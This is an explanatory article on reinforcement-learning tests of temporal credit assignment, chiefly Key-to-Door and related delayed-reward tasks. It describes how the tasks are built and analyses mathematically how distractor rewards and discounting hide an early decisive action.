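# Key-to-Door and related delayed-consequence tasks as tests of credit assignment

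## The credit-assignment problem and the idea of a known decisive action

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In Key-to-Door, a small test task from that field, the program can pick up a key early in each run. It then spends a long stretch collecting apples, which each give a small reward and are unrelated to the key. At the end it meets a door that opens, for a further reward, only if it has the key. Researchers use this and similar tasks to test whether a learning method can solve the credit-assignment problem, which is to connect a late reward with the early action that made it possible. The designers wrote that connection into the rules, so they can check whether a method has found it. In most other tasks nobody can check, because nobody knows what the correct connection is.

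### One day with an umbrella

The "umbrella problem" is a more everyday example. Someone takes an umbrella on a cloudy morning, goes through a long working day full of events that the umbrella doesn't affect, and needs it in the rain on the way home. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues, 2021) describes this scenario, and *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a stylised version among its diagnostic experiments.

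The commuter stands for the agent, the program that makes the decisions. Everything the agent acts on is the environment, and the environment's situation at a given moment is the state. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each available action in each state. At first, the commuter's policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. An episode is one day, from leaving home to coming back, and each episode starts afresh except for what the agent has learned. After each action, the agent receives a number from the environment, called the reward. Suppose the agent receives ten rewards a day. Nine come at work and are worth 1 point each on average, whatever happened in the morning. The other comes from the walk home in the rain and is worth 2 points if the agent stays dry and nothing if it gets wet.

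The return is the sum of rewards from a given timestep to the end of the episode, so an average day with the umbrella returns 11 points and an average day without it returns 9. Many methods shrink distant rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every timestep of delay. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* that at γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 1/e, or 37%, of its original value. The umbrella day is short enough to leave γ at 1.

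A value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect if it follows its policy from there. For the coin-tossing commuter the value of the morning state is 10. The advantage of an action is how much better its expected return is than the average over the policy's actions in that state: +1 for taking the umbrella, −1 for leaving it. Zheng and colleagues derive the general case. If an episode has T rewards, the first T − 1 of them average μ, and the opening action a₀ affects only the last one, then

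$$V(s_0) = (T-1)\mu + \mathbb{E}[R_T], \qquad A(s_0,a_0) = \mathbb{E}[R_T \mid a_0] - \mathbb{E}[R_T].$$

The rewards from the working day count toward the value but cancel out of the advantage, because on average they are the same whether or not you take the umbrella.

The agent, however, does not have averages to learn from. It has episodes. A policy-gradient method runs an episode and then changes the policy's adjustable parameters θ by

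$$\Delta\theta = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t;\theta)\, \mathcal{R}_t,$$

where π is the policy, h_t is the agent's internal summary of what it has observed so far, and 𝓡_t is the return from timestep t. In words: every action the agent took becomes more likely, in proportion to the return that followed it. In practice most methods first subtract an estimate of the value, so that a better day than expected pushes the day's actions up and a worse one pushes them down.

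On a bad day, the agent carries the umbrella, work pays 4 points instead of 9, and the agent walks home dry. The return is 6, four below the value, so the update makes the agent less likely to take the umbrella tomorrow, even though the umbrella kept it dry. Such errors average out over enough days, but that may take a great many.

This is a small example of the credit-assignment problem. Zheng and colleagues write that the agent has to credit the morning action with the reward that comes very late, and learn not to credit it with the many rewards in between, which are much closer to it in time. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it.

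One of the oldest answers, and still one of the most common, is to give an action less credit the longer ago it happened. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, calls time an imperfect proxy for relevance, which seems fair. This rule fails in the umbrella example, and also when a long sequence of correct steps ends in one mistake, because the correct steps then share the blame.

### Why an ordinary task cannot show where the credit belongs

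The umbrella story has an obvious answer only because the storyteller supplies it. The answer is less obvious for an agent built on a large language model, which works through a task over many turns, calling tools as it goes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for such systems, cites one software-engineering setup in which runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and were judged a success or failure only at the end. A credit-assignment method may produce a number for every turn of a failed run, but somebody can check those numbers only if they already know which turn was to blame.

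One way around this is to ask people, as several groups have done for failed runs of language-model agents. Their procedures show how much the resulting labels depend on judgment. Annotators for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) were told to "allow for some subjectivity" and to name a single responsible agent even where no agent made an obvious mistake. They wrote down their doubts and settled them later by discussion and vote. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators, each with at least a year of experience building and debugging such systems, went through three rounds and discussed the cases until they all agreed.

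Identifying the decisive step is also hard for language models. In *ReCast* (2026), three frontier models each picked the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three chose the same step in 766 runs, just over half, and 384 runs needed manual review. Unanimous agreement probably reflects something real about the run, but it doesn't establish that the chosen step is correct, because all three models could be wrong together.

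Credit assignment is difficult partly because "the step that caused the failure" has more than one reasonable meaning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two sets of labels on 88 runs and warns that they need not coincide. One set marks the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, and the other marks the earliest step where the run went wrong in a way that led to the failure. If a commuter misreads the forecast at 7:00 and leaves without an umbrella at 7:30, the failure originates at 7:00, but the decisive step is arguably the one at 7:30.

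These labels are then used to evaluate learned rewards, the per-step rewards that a trained model produces in place of the environment. In one test, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) treats the step with the lowest learned reward as the method's guess at the decisive error and checks whether it matches the label in each of 184 failed runs. The test is sensible, but when the guess and the label differ, it is unclear which is wrong.

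More logs would not necessarily help. Zhang gives a short proof that a record of observations, actions and outcomes can leave even the sign of an action's credit undetermined. The umbrella example can illustrate the proof. Suppose that the commuter takes the umbrella on half of all days because of something not in the record, and that every evening ends well. A good evening scores 1 and a bad one scores 0.

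In one world that fits this record, the commuter would have got soaked without the umbrella on the days they took it, and taking it on the other days would have done no harm. The average effect of taking it is then +½. In a second world, the umbrella days would have ended well without it, and on the other days a gale would have made carrying it dangerous. The average effect is then −½. Both worlds produce the same record, so no method can tell them apart without either replaying the same morning with the other action or relying on assumptions about what prompted the choice.

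A high score also does not prove that an agent assigned credit correctly. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that returns can improve because of better exploration, optimisation or internal representations, or by luck. They accept that when two algorithms differ only in how they assign credit, a statistically significant gain is generally evidence of better credit assignment. Such comparisons are harder to arrange than they seem, and even a well-controlled one shows only that one method's credit was more useful than another's, not which actions received it.

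### Writing the cause into the rules

The remedy is to build the environment around a known cause. The umbrella experiment of Osband and colleagues is designed so that only the first decision matters, and the experimenter can vary the episode length from 1 to 100 steps. In Key-to-Door, the simulator tracks whether the agent holds the key, and the door opens if it does. Picking up the key is therefore the decisive action, apple-picking fills the distractor interval, and opening the door gives the late reward. The simulator can log the timestep of the pickup in every episode, so nobody has to identify the decisive action by reading a transcript.

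A simulator also offers a way out of the two-worlds problem. It can return to the moment before the pickup and play the episode on with a different action. Zhang shows that if both branches start from the same restored state and continue under the same conditions, the average difference in their returns is an unbiased estimate of what the action contributed, relative to the chosen alternative. (Which alternative to choose, and whether the steps that led up to the key deserve a share, depends on how one defines correct credit.)

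This design makes the task less realistic. Hung and colleagues, who gave the task its three phases of key, apples and door, call the structure "contrived" themselves. They defend it because it lets them set the length of the delay and the variance of the rewards during it.

A researcher can use such a task to test whether the agent learns the early action, by counting in the logs how often it picks up the key and opens the door. The total return is a poor measure because it combines the reward for opening the door with the rewards for collecting apples, which is much easier to learn. Hung and colleagues therefore focus on the reward in the last phase.

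The researcher can also check whether the method internally assigns credit to the pickup. This requires reading the learned reward or the credit weight (a learned number for how much a later reward counts towards an earlier step) at every timestep and comparing these values with the log. Osband and colleagues deliberately leave this check out of their standard analysis. They measure only what an observer can see in the environment, which lets them compare algorithms that have no internal parts in common. This is reasonable for a general benchmark, but it means that a good score on their umbrella experiment is evidence only about behaviour.

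The two answers can differ. Given enough days, the plain policy-gradient agent in the bad-day example learns to take the umbrella, even though each day's update credits the umbrella with everything that happened at the office, so the credit in any one episode is mostly noise. Conversely, a method might assign credit perfectly whenever the agent opens the door but still fail because of poor exploration, with the agent rarely finding the key.

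Knowing that all of an agent's actions were optimal is not enough to identify which one determined the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which only the first action affects the outcome. Once the agent has made the right first move, every later action is optimal because none can change the result.

The behavioural answer may be enough for someone who only wants the door open, but not for someone who wants to train an agent on a learned reward and know whether that reward reflects the intended task. The reward model has learned some regularity that goes with success, and the agent will pursue that regularity whether or not it matches the intended task. Zhang treats learned step scores as proxies until someone has calibrated them against real interventions or continuations. This need is common, since 32 of the 42 method papers in the survey's close audit propose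 mechanisms for dealing with intermediate steps whose correctness nobody can check directly.

Suppose the key is always in the same corner of the room. A learned reward for reaching the corner and a learned reward for picking up the key will train agents that behave identically, and both agents will open the door. The door reward therefore can't distinguish the two learned rewards in this room. If the agent picks up the key automatically on arrival, they will even peak at the same timestep. But if the key is moved, the agent trained to reach the corner will still walk there. Because researchers can control where the key is, they can run the reward model on episodes in which the agent reaches an empty corner and check whether the learned reward still rises.

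## How Key-to-Door and similar tasks are built

Hung and colleagues released Key-to-Door in a 2018 preprint and published it in *Nature Communications* in 2019. In their version, the simulator places the key at random in each episode, so an agent that learns only to visit one corner will usually miss it. Other researchers have since rebuilt the task under the same name with different rooms, rewards and observations, and some of their versions test rather different abilities.

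### An episode of the original task

An episode begins in a map of two square rooms joined by a short passage. The agent starts in a corner of one room, and the key may be in either. At each step the agent receives a first-person colour image, along with its own last action and reward, and chooses one of six movements. It has 75 steps, or five seconds, to find the key. Touching the key earns no reward. The key then disappears, and a black rectangle covers most of the top half of the image for one second.

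The simulator then moves the agent to a large open room for 30 seconds, or 450 steps. The room has 120 places where an apple can appear, each with a 30% chance, so there are 36 apples on average. Each apple gives 5 points, so an agent that collects them all earns about 180 points.

The last room is a corridor with a locked door halfway along. An agent can open the door by walking into it, but only if it touched the key earlier. The room's only reward is 10 points for reaching an object on the far side of the door. Those points are only about 5% of what a perfect agent earns in an episode, and an agent that ignores the key can still earn the other 95%.

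Hung and colleagues also built variants of the apple room. In one the apples are worth nothing, and in another there are always exactly 36 of them. In a third, each apple pays r points with probability 1/r and otherwise pays nothing. The average total then stays at 36 points whatever the value of r, but for an agent that collects every apple the variance is

$$120\left[0.3\cdot\tfrac{1}{r}\cdot r^2-0.3^2\right]=36\,(r-0.3).$$

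Raising r from 1 to 10 increases the variance from about 25 to about 349. A researcher can therefore make the distractor interval noisier without raising its average reward. Variation in the apple rewards hides the effect of the key.

Because the key moves, the timestep of the pickup varies from episode to episode. One agent may touch the key at step 12 and another at step 70, and some never touch it. Researchers therefore have to align episodes at the pickup before averaging credit across them. If they average by timestep instead, even a method that puts all its credit exactly on the pickup will appear to spread it over the whole key phase.

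The black rectangle stays on the screen for 15 steps, even if the agent moves to the apple room during that time. A method that assigns credit to observations rather than actions could reasonably credit any of those steps. If the agent picks up the key at the last moment, most of them fall inside the distractor interval.

### Causing an event and acquiring information

Hung and colleagues distinguish causation tasks, in which an early action changes something in the environment that matters later, from information acquisition tasks, in which the early action changes only what the agent has observed. Key-to-Door is a causation task.

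Their main example of information acquisition is Active Visual Match. It uses the same two-room map as Key-to-Door, but with a coloured square at a random place on the walls instead of a key. After the usual 30-second apple phase, the agent enters a room with four coloured squares, one of which matches the colour from the first phase. It has five seconds to step on a pad in front of one of them. Stepping on the matching pad earns 10 points, and stepping on any other earns 1. The matching square is there whether or not the agent found the first one, but an agent that never saw the colour can only guess.

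The decisive action here, seeing a coloured square, is harder to log than touching the key in Key-to-Door. The simulator can record a touch as yes or no, but an agent may glimpse the square from an angle, or for a single frame at the edge of the image, so someone has to decide how good a view counts as having seen it.

Guessing also pays. An agent that always steps on a random pad earns on average

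$$\tfrac14\cdot 10+\tfrac34\cdot 1=3.25$$

points in the last room, whereas in Key-to-Door an agent without the key earns zero there. The agent may also see the square by accident, since the map is small. Agents that had not learned to search for the square still scored about 4.5, which is what one would expect if they knew the colour in a little under a fifth of episodes and guessed in the rest. A score above 3.25 is therefore weak evidence of credit assignment, unless the log also shows the agent searching for the square.

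A more demanding task of this type, Latent Information Acquisition, starts with three unfamiliar objects. When the agent touches one, a quarter-second green or red flash shows whether it is good or bad. After the apple-collecting phase, the same objects reappear in new positions. Touching a good one now adds 20 points, and touching a bad one subtracts 10. Up to three early touches in an episode can therefore matter later, and each helps the agent decide what to do about only one object.

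### Memory length and credit length

These tasks differ from tests of memory, in which an agent may need to remember something for a long time without having to credit any early action. The two are easy to confuse because something early in the episode matters much later in both. Hung and colleagues built a control task, Passive Visual Match, to show the difference. It is the same as Active Visual Match except that the agent starts in a short corridor facing the coloured square, so it sees the colour whatever it does.

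Two lengths help separate memory from credit assignment. The memory length is how many steps back the agent has to look for information it needs now, and the credit length is how many steps ahead it has to look for the reward that should influence its current action. In Passive Visual Match, the memory length is at least 450 steps because the agent has to remember the colour throughout the apple phase. The credit length is at most 75 steps because only the choice of pad affects the matching reward, and the agent makes that choice no more than five seconds before the reward.

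Hung and colleagues checked this with an agent whose discount factor was 0.96. At that setting, a reward 25 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and one on the far side of the apple room counts for almost nothing. The agent still solved the task. Another agent, without an external memory store, did only slightly better than chance.

In Key-to-Door, the best action in the corridor is to walk towards the door, whether or not the agent has the key, so the agent doesn't have to remember anything to choose well. But the reward for picking up the key comes more than 450 steps later, so the credit length is very long.

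| Task | What the policy must remember across the apple phase | Does an action in the first phase affect the late reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Passive Visual Match | The colour | No |
| Active Visual Match | The colour | Yes, by finding the colour |
| Key-to-Door | Nothing | Yes, by picking up the key |

An agent's policy in Key-to-Door could do without memory, but predicting reward in the corridor requires it. The corridor looks the same with and without the key, so the agent has to recall whether it picked the key up. Many learning methods depend on such predictions. Temporal Value Transport, which Hung and colleagues introduced along with the task, credits the earlier steps that the agent recalls while predicting reward. Key-to-Door is therefore partly a test of memory for that method.

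Agents with an ordinary recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step, also learned to fetch the key when the apple rewards varied little, so a large memory is apparently not the main requirement.

The control, Passive Visual Match, helps diagnose failures on Active Visual Match. An agent that fails the active task may have forgotten the colour or never learned to look for it. If the same agent passes the passive task, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Passing the passive task alone is no evidence that an agent can assign credit over a delay of any length.

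### Later versions of Key-to-Door

Most later versions replace the three-dimensional rooms with a small grid. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) used one with a short apple phase and fixed rewards. Zheng and colleagues built another that let them vary the apple rewards more freely. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) introduced a pair of tasks that differ only in their apple rewards. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) adapted Mesnard and colleagues' version by removing the apples.

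| Version | Phases | Rewards in the interval | Late reward | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hung and colleagues | 75 steps, 450 steps, then the door corridor | About 36 apples, 5 points each | 10 | First-person image |
| Raposo and colleagues | 15, 60 and up to 10 steps | Apples, 1 point each | 5 | Grid |
| Zheng and colleagues | 15, 90 and 15 steps | 1 to 20 apples of random value | 10 | Full view of the current room, plus a "has key" flag |
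| Mesnard and colleagues, low variance | Three rooms | 10 apples, 1 point each | 1 | Partial view of a grid |
| Mesnard and colleagues, high variance | Three rooms | 10 apples, all worth 1 or all worth 10 | 1 | Partial view of a grid |
| Chen and colleagues | Three rooms, the middle one empty | None | 1 | Grid, with the whole episode available as context |

In the original task, the door's reward comes about 450 steps after the pickup, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it keeps only about 1% of its value in the return at the pickup. In the grid versions, it keeps about 40% with a 90-step delay and about 55% with a 60-step delay. If an agent fails a grid version, the delay alone is probably not the cause, and the apples are a more likely one.

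Zheng and colleagues set the mean μ and variance σ² of the reward from each apple. An apple gives μτ points with probability 1/τ and otherwise gives nothing, where τ = σ²/μ² + 1. With a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, for example, τ is 2, so each apple is equally likely to give 10 points or nothing. They ran nine combinations of three means and three variances.

The number of apples is also random, anywhere from 1 to 20 with equal probability. If the agent collects every apple, the varying number alone gives the total apple reward a variance of about 831, while the lottery in the example just given adds about 263. Because σ² is the variance of a single apple's reward, the total reward from the distractor phase can still vary widely in this version when σ² is low.

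In the high-variance task of Mesnard and colleagues, the apples in an episode are either all worth 1 point or all worth 10. An agent that collects all ten apples earns either 10 or 100 points from them, and the door adds 1. If the two values are equally likely, the standard deviation of the apple total is 45 points. It would be only about 14 if each apple's value were drawn separately, because high and low values would partly cancel out.

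Because the apples share one value, a single apple reveals the value of all the others. A learning method that looks back over the episode can then allow for that value when it judges the earlier actions. Mesnard and colleagues designed their method to use hindsight in this way, by separating what the agent did from luck that it could not influence. The task is a fair test of that idea but a rather favourable one, because if each apple's value were drawn separately, the method would have to keep track of all the values to make the same allowance.

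Chen and colleagues changed the task the most. They left the middle room empty, so no other rewards compete with the door's. Their agent learns from a fixed set of episodes, recorded from another agent moving at random, instead of exploring. Random movement opens the door in 3.1% of episodes, so 1,000 of them contain about 31 successes. Because the model can receive the whole episode as context, it does not have to compress what happened in the key room into a limited memory.

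Without apples, the task still has a long gap between an action and its reward, which is a legitimate thing to test. But the final reward now also separates episodes with a pickup from most of those without one. Every successful episode must include picking up the key, so a program can keep only the successful episodes and imitate them. With 10,000 episodes, this filter succeeded 95.1% of the time, against 94.6% for the Decision Transformer, the model Chen and colleagues were testing. The filter does not identify which step mattered, so a high success rate on this version cannot show that a method has located the pickup.

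### The "has key" flag

In the version by Zheng and colleagues, the agent receives a flag along with the picture of the room. The flag is 0 until the agent picks up the key and 1 from then on. This makes their version fully observable, unlike the original, and they describe this as the primary difference between the two.

The flag removes the need for memory. Suppose an agent picks up the key in half its episodes and opens the door whenever it can. Midway through the apple room, the remaining apples don't indicate whether it has the key. Without the flag or a memory of the first room, its best prediction of the door reward is the average, 5 points. With the flag, the current observation is enough to predict 10 points if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't.

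This also changes how credit can reach the pickup. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, adjusts the prediction at each step towards the reward received plus the prediction at the next step. In the version with the flag, observations with and without the key always differ, so the value of holding the key can pass back through the apple room to the key room. The prediction then rises when the agent picks up the key, which immediately reinforces that action. If nothing in the agent's observation or memory distinguishes the two cases, their values mix and credit no longer passes back to the pickup.

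Even with the flag, the agent faces a credit-assignment problem, because the pickup comes at least 90 steps before the door and the agent has to learn the flag's value from returns that include all the apples. But the flag helps some methods more than others. Temporal Value Transport sends credit to the steps that an agent recalls, and an agent that can read the flag has little reason to recall the key room at the door. This could help explain why the method learned slowly when Zheng and colleagues tried it on their version, although the two versions differ in other ways too. Because of these differences, scores on the two versions are not interchangeable.

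The flag also affects how a learned reward should be checked. A reward model that scores one observation at a time receives a flag value of 1 at the pickup and at every later step. It may learn to give a high reward whenever the flag is on, which would show that it detects the key but not that it has identified the pickup action. The reward should rise when the flag changes and then fall again, which requires the model to compare consecutive observations or receive the action as input.

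Running the same method with and without the flag shows most clearly how much the flag contributes. If an agent learns to fetch the key with the flag but not without it, it probably has trouble remembering or representing the key. If it fails in both cases, memory is a less likely explanation, and the researcher can check whether the apples or the agent's exploration is causing the failure.

### Related tasks with one decisive event

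Some tasks related to Key-to-Door are simpler. In the umbrella problem, the decisive timestep is always the first, so finding it doesn't require a log. Zheng and colleagues used seven tasks that Osband and colleagues tag for credit assignment, including the umbrella tasks. Zheng and colleagues note that all but one are also tagged for other challenges, so a poor score on one of those six does not necessarily indicate a failure of credit assignment.

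Raposo and colleagues built a chain of 17 positions in which the agent starts in the middle and moves left or right for 10 steps. The trigger is the position seven steps to the right of the start. The episode ends with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the trigger, and with no reward otherwise. There are no apples or other distractions. To imitate an infinitely long delay, they set the discount factor to zero for the final transition. No value can pass back across that transition, so an agent that relies on temporal-difference learning alone cannot connect the trigger with the reward, however long it trains.

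The chain also makes exploration difficult. Raposo and colleagues put the chance that a randomly moving agent reaches the trigger at 0.8%, which matches the probability of seven moves to the right in a row. Allowing for one step back raises the chance to about 2%, but the agent still has very few successful episodes to learn from.

Other variants keep the key and change the sign of the rewards. In Two Negative Keys, by Hung and colleagues, the agent finds a red key and a blue key in opposite corners and can use only the first one it touches. The penalty is 1 point for opening the door with the red key, 10 for opening it with the blue key, and 20 for failing to get through. Every episode ends with a penalty, so a method that discouraged any action followed by a negative reward would teach the agent to leave both keys alone. The agent should instead learn to take the red key, because the alternatives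 are worse. Raposo and colleagues used a milder version, with penalties of 1, 2 and 5.

They also tried a version in which opening the door earns no reward, but each step in the last room loses the agent 1 point. Opening the door ends the episode, so the key lets the agent cut short a penalty period of up to 10 steps. The key's benefit is therefore the penalties the agent avoids, spread over several timesteps. A method that looks for one large reward at the end and traces it back to a cause will find no such reward. To credit the key, it has to compare the episode with what would normally have happened.

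### Tasks with several decisive actions

In the ordinary version of Catch, a simple video game, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls and receives 1 point for each catch. Raposo and colleagues made a version that withholds all the points until the end, so an agent that catches seven of the 20 balls receives a single reward of 7. The ordinary game supplies the reference credit, the credit that each step ought to receive, because it shows that each catch was worth 1 point. The same method works for any task whose rewards add up, so researchers don't need to design a key or a door.

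In Delayed Catch, unlike Key-to-Door, no single action decides the reward. Each catch contributes a small share of it, and that share shrinks as the number of balls grows. Giving all the credit to one step, which would be right in Key-to-Door, would be badly wrong here. The agent receives no unrelated rewards while it waits, so the game tests how a method divides a delayed reward but not how it ignores distractions.

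Zheng and colleagues designed a branching task that allows a more detailed check. In the first phase, the agent makes a series of two-way choices and receives no reward. In the second phase, it makes no choices and receives +1 or −1 at every transition along a path that its earlier choices determined. Each reward depends on some of the choices but not on others. For the version of depth 8, the designers could record all of these dependencies in a large grid of ones and zeros. Researchers can compare a method's credit weights with this grid entry by entry to see whether the method has connected each choice with the right rewards or has learned only that early choices matter. Versions of depth 4 and 16 show whether the result holds for smaller and larger grids.

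Key-to-Door-to-Match, from Hung and colleagues, combines their two types of task in five phases. The agent picks up a key, collects apples for 15 seconds and then uses the key to open a door with a coloured square behind it. After another 15 seconds of apples, it chooses among four squares, as in Active Visual Match. Neither the key nor the door earns any reward directly. The key is useful only because it lets the agent see the colour, which helps only in the last room.

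This allows a test of whether credit travels back in stages. A method may learn that seeing the colour leads to a better choice at the end, but fail to learn that the key leads to seeing the colour. The agent would then open the door whenever it happened to have the key, but make no effort to get the key. This pattern can be seen in the log, which records the pickup and the opening separately. It is less obvious how much credit each deserves, since the agent needs both to do better than guessing.

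Mesnard and colleagues combined several delayed tasks in one episode of 140 steps. In a "query" room the agent picks one of two coloured boxes, and in a later "answer" room it learns which box was correct and is rewarded if it chose that one. Each task has its own visual background and its own rule for which colours are correct. The rooms of different tasks follow one another in a random order, so the agent may answer two other queries before it is rewarded for the first. Some tasks give much larger rewards than others.

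In this design, the late rewards of each task serve as distractions for the others, so there is no separate apple room. A fixed rule such as "credit the first room with whatever happens in the last" would work in Key-to-Door but fails here because the delay and the order change from episode to episode. The agent has to use the background to match each reward with the right query. The log also has to record which earlier choice earned each reward.

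## Why rewards in the interval hide the effect of the early action

An agent that leaves the key behind may fail for any of three reasons. The door's reward may come so late that discounting shrinks it to almost nothing. The apple rewards may vary so much that they hide the key's effect. Or the agent may pick up the key so rarely that it has almost no successes to learn from. Key-to-Door usually combines all of these, so a low score alone doesn't show which one caused the failure.

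### What discounting does to the door's reward

In Zheng and colleagues' version of Key-to-Door, the agent receives the door's 10 points at least 90 steps after picking up the key. A discount factor of 0.92 reduces the value of those points at the pickup to at most 0.92⁹⁰, or about 0.055%, of the full amount, while a factor of 0.99 leaves up to about 40%.

| Discount factor | Value at the pickup of 10 points, 90 steps away | Value at the pickup of 10 points, 450 steps away |
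|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.92 | 0.0055 | practically zero |

With a discount factor of 0.92, an apple worth 5 points and ten steps away counts for about 2.2 points, roughly 400 times as much as the door. Zheng and colleagues used this discount factor for two of the methods they compared, so those methods had to rely on their own credit mechanisms to learn about the key.

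Discounting reduces variance by leaving out distant rewards that an action probably did not affect. This helps an agent learn to collect apples, because a step towards an apple is rewarded almost at once. Not discounting is the obvious remedy for the delay between the key and the door, but it would lose this benefit. Raposo and colleagues note that a high discount factor is therefore not generally an advantage in Key-to-Door, even for an agent with no other way of learning about the key.

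Discounting cannot reduce the noise that hides the key, however. Suppose that the n steps after the pickup each bring an unrelated reward with variance v, independently of one another, and that having the key adds D points at step n. The squared effect of the key, divided by the variance of the unrelated rewards, is

$$\frac{\gamma^{2n}D^2}{v\sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma^{2k}}=\frac{D^2}{v\sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma^{-2(n-k)}}.$$

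Discounting lowers the ratio because the door comes after the apples, so its reward shrinks more than theirs. In the right-hand sum, every term is 1 without discounting, but discounting raises every term except the last above 1. Over 90 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 divides the ratio by about 2.8, and a factor of 0.92 divides it by about 200,000.

Raposo and colleagues tested delay in tasks without apples. In their chain task, where no value can pass back across the final transition, the plain agent failed, as they expected. In Delayed Catch, where all the points come at the end, the same agent averaged 13 catches out of 20 after 200 million steps, although it had no trouble with the ordinary game. Its performance fell quickly as they added more balls to each episode.

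Delayed Catch does not completely isolate delay, because the reward for each catch is combined with the rewards for the others. If an agent catches each ball half the time, the other 19 balls add a variance of 4.75 to the final reward, while a single catch adds only 1 point. Discounting can suppress most of this noise in the ordinary game, where each catch is rewarded immediately, but no discount factor can separate the points in the delayed game, because they all arrive together.

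### Deriving the signal-to-noise ratio

Hung and colleagues derive a formula for how much the apple rewards interfere with learning about the key. The formula applies to a policy-gradient agent that does not discount future rewards. They define the signal as the squared length of the agent's average update, and the noise as the variance of the update across episodes.

Let g be the sum of the policy gradients for all the actions in the key phase:

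$$g=\sum_{t\in\text{key phase}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t;\theta).$$

Let X be the total apple reward and Y the reward in the last room. The key phase has no rewards of its own, so the return from any step in it is X + Y. After the agent subtracts the average return, what remains is x + y, where x and y are the amounts by which X and Y differ from their averages. The part of the update that concerns the key phase is then

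$$\Delta\theta=g\,(x+y).$$

The average update is E[gx] + E[gy]. The average of g is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. If the apple reward x is independent of what happened in the key phase, E[gx] equals E[g]E[x], which is also zero. The average update is then E[gy], which depends on the door's reward y alone, so the apples do not bias it.

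The apples do affect the variance. In a single episode, the update differs from its average by

$$g\,x+\big(g\,y-\mathbb{E}[g\,y]\big).$$

When x is independent of everything else here, the variances of the two parts simply add up. The variance of the first part is Var(X) multiplied by C, the average squared length of g, which does not depend on the rewards. The second part has the variance that the update would have if there were no apples. This gives

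$$\text{SNR}\approx\frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}[g\,y]\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Var}(X)\,C+\operatorname{Var}(g\,y)}.$$

The result is approximate because the agent's memory carries over from one phase to the next, so the phases are not fully independent. Hung and colleagues assume this dependence is weak and ignore it.

The average apple reward does not appear in the formula. If an agent earns exactly 180 points from apples in every episode, it can subtract them. If it earns 180 on average but sometimes 150 and sometimes 210, the difference from 180 remains in the update and obscures the 10 points from the door. When the apple variance is large, doubling it halves the signal-to-noise ratio. Averaging the update over S independent episodes multiplies the ratio by S, but requires S times as much data.

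A simpler case shows how delay and rarity enter the same formula. Suppose that the agent makes only one choice in the key phase and picks up the key with probability p. Having the key adds D points to the late reward, and the apple total has variance V. If the policy has a single parameter θ, the log-odds of picking up the key, then g is 1 − p when the agent picks it up and −p when it does not. The formula becomes

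$$\text{SNR}=\frac{p(1-p)\,D^2}{V+(1-2p)^2D^2}.$$

The ratio is lower when discounting reduces D, when variable apple rewards increase V, and when p is small because the agent rarely picks up the key.

D also depends on what the agent can do later. If an agent with the key reaches the goal behind the door only half the time, the key adds 5 points on average instead of 10. In Active Visual Match, where the agent must find a coloured square and later choose its match, seeing the colour doesn't increase the agent's expected reward until it has learned to use that information.

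### How many episodes it takes to see the key's effect

Suppose that an episode always has ten apples, each with an independent reward of variance 25. The total then has a variance of 250. A researcher compares the average return of n episodes with the key and n episodes without it. If the door reward does not vary within each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2V/n). For a true difference D to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs

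$$n=\frac{2(1.96)^2V}{D^2}\approx\frac{7.7\,V}{D^2}$$

episodes. That is about 19 episodes per group when the key adds 10 points and about 1,900 when it adds 1 point. The table applies the same calculation to published versions of the task, assuming that the agent collects every apple and opens the door whenever it has the key.

| Setting | Variance of the apple total | Value of the key | Episodes per group |
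|---|---|---|---|
| Ten apples with variance 25 each | 250 | 10 | 19 |
| The same apples, smaller door reward | 250 | 1 | 1,900 |
| Hung and colleagues, standard apple room | 630 | 10 | 48 |
| Zheng and colleagues, apples with mean 5 and variance 25 | 1,094 | 10 | 84 |
| Mesnard and colleagues, high variance | 2,025 | 1 | 15,600 |

Even these numbers are too low, because when the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference passes the threshold only about half the time. Detecting it in 80% of experiments takes about twice as many episodes.

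An agent needs far more episodes than this because it doesn't know that it should compare episodes with and without the key. In the original task, it takes up to 75 actions in the key phase, and noise from the apple rewards affects the update for every one, though only some help it reach the key. It may also pick up the key in far fewer than half its episodes. The table is therefore useful for comparing tasks, but not for predicting how long training will take.

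### What happened when researchers varied the noise

Hung and colleagues tested the prediction on Key-to-Door with agents that used an LSTM, a standard kind of recurrent network. They kept the average apple total at 36 points and set its variance to 25, 100, 196 or 361. At low variance the agents learned to fetch the key, but their performance got steadily worse as the variance rose.

The paper gives the discount factor of these agents as 1 in the main text and 0.998 in the supplement. The difference probably matters little, since even at 0.998 the door's 10 points are worth about 4 at the pickup. A poorly chosen learning rate is also an unlikely explanation, because Hung and colleagues tried five learning rates at the highest variance, and the one they had used throughout worked best.

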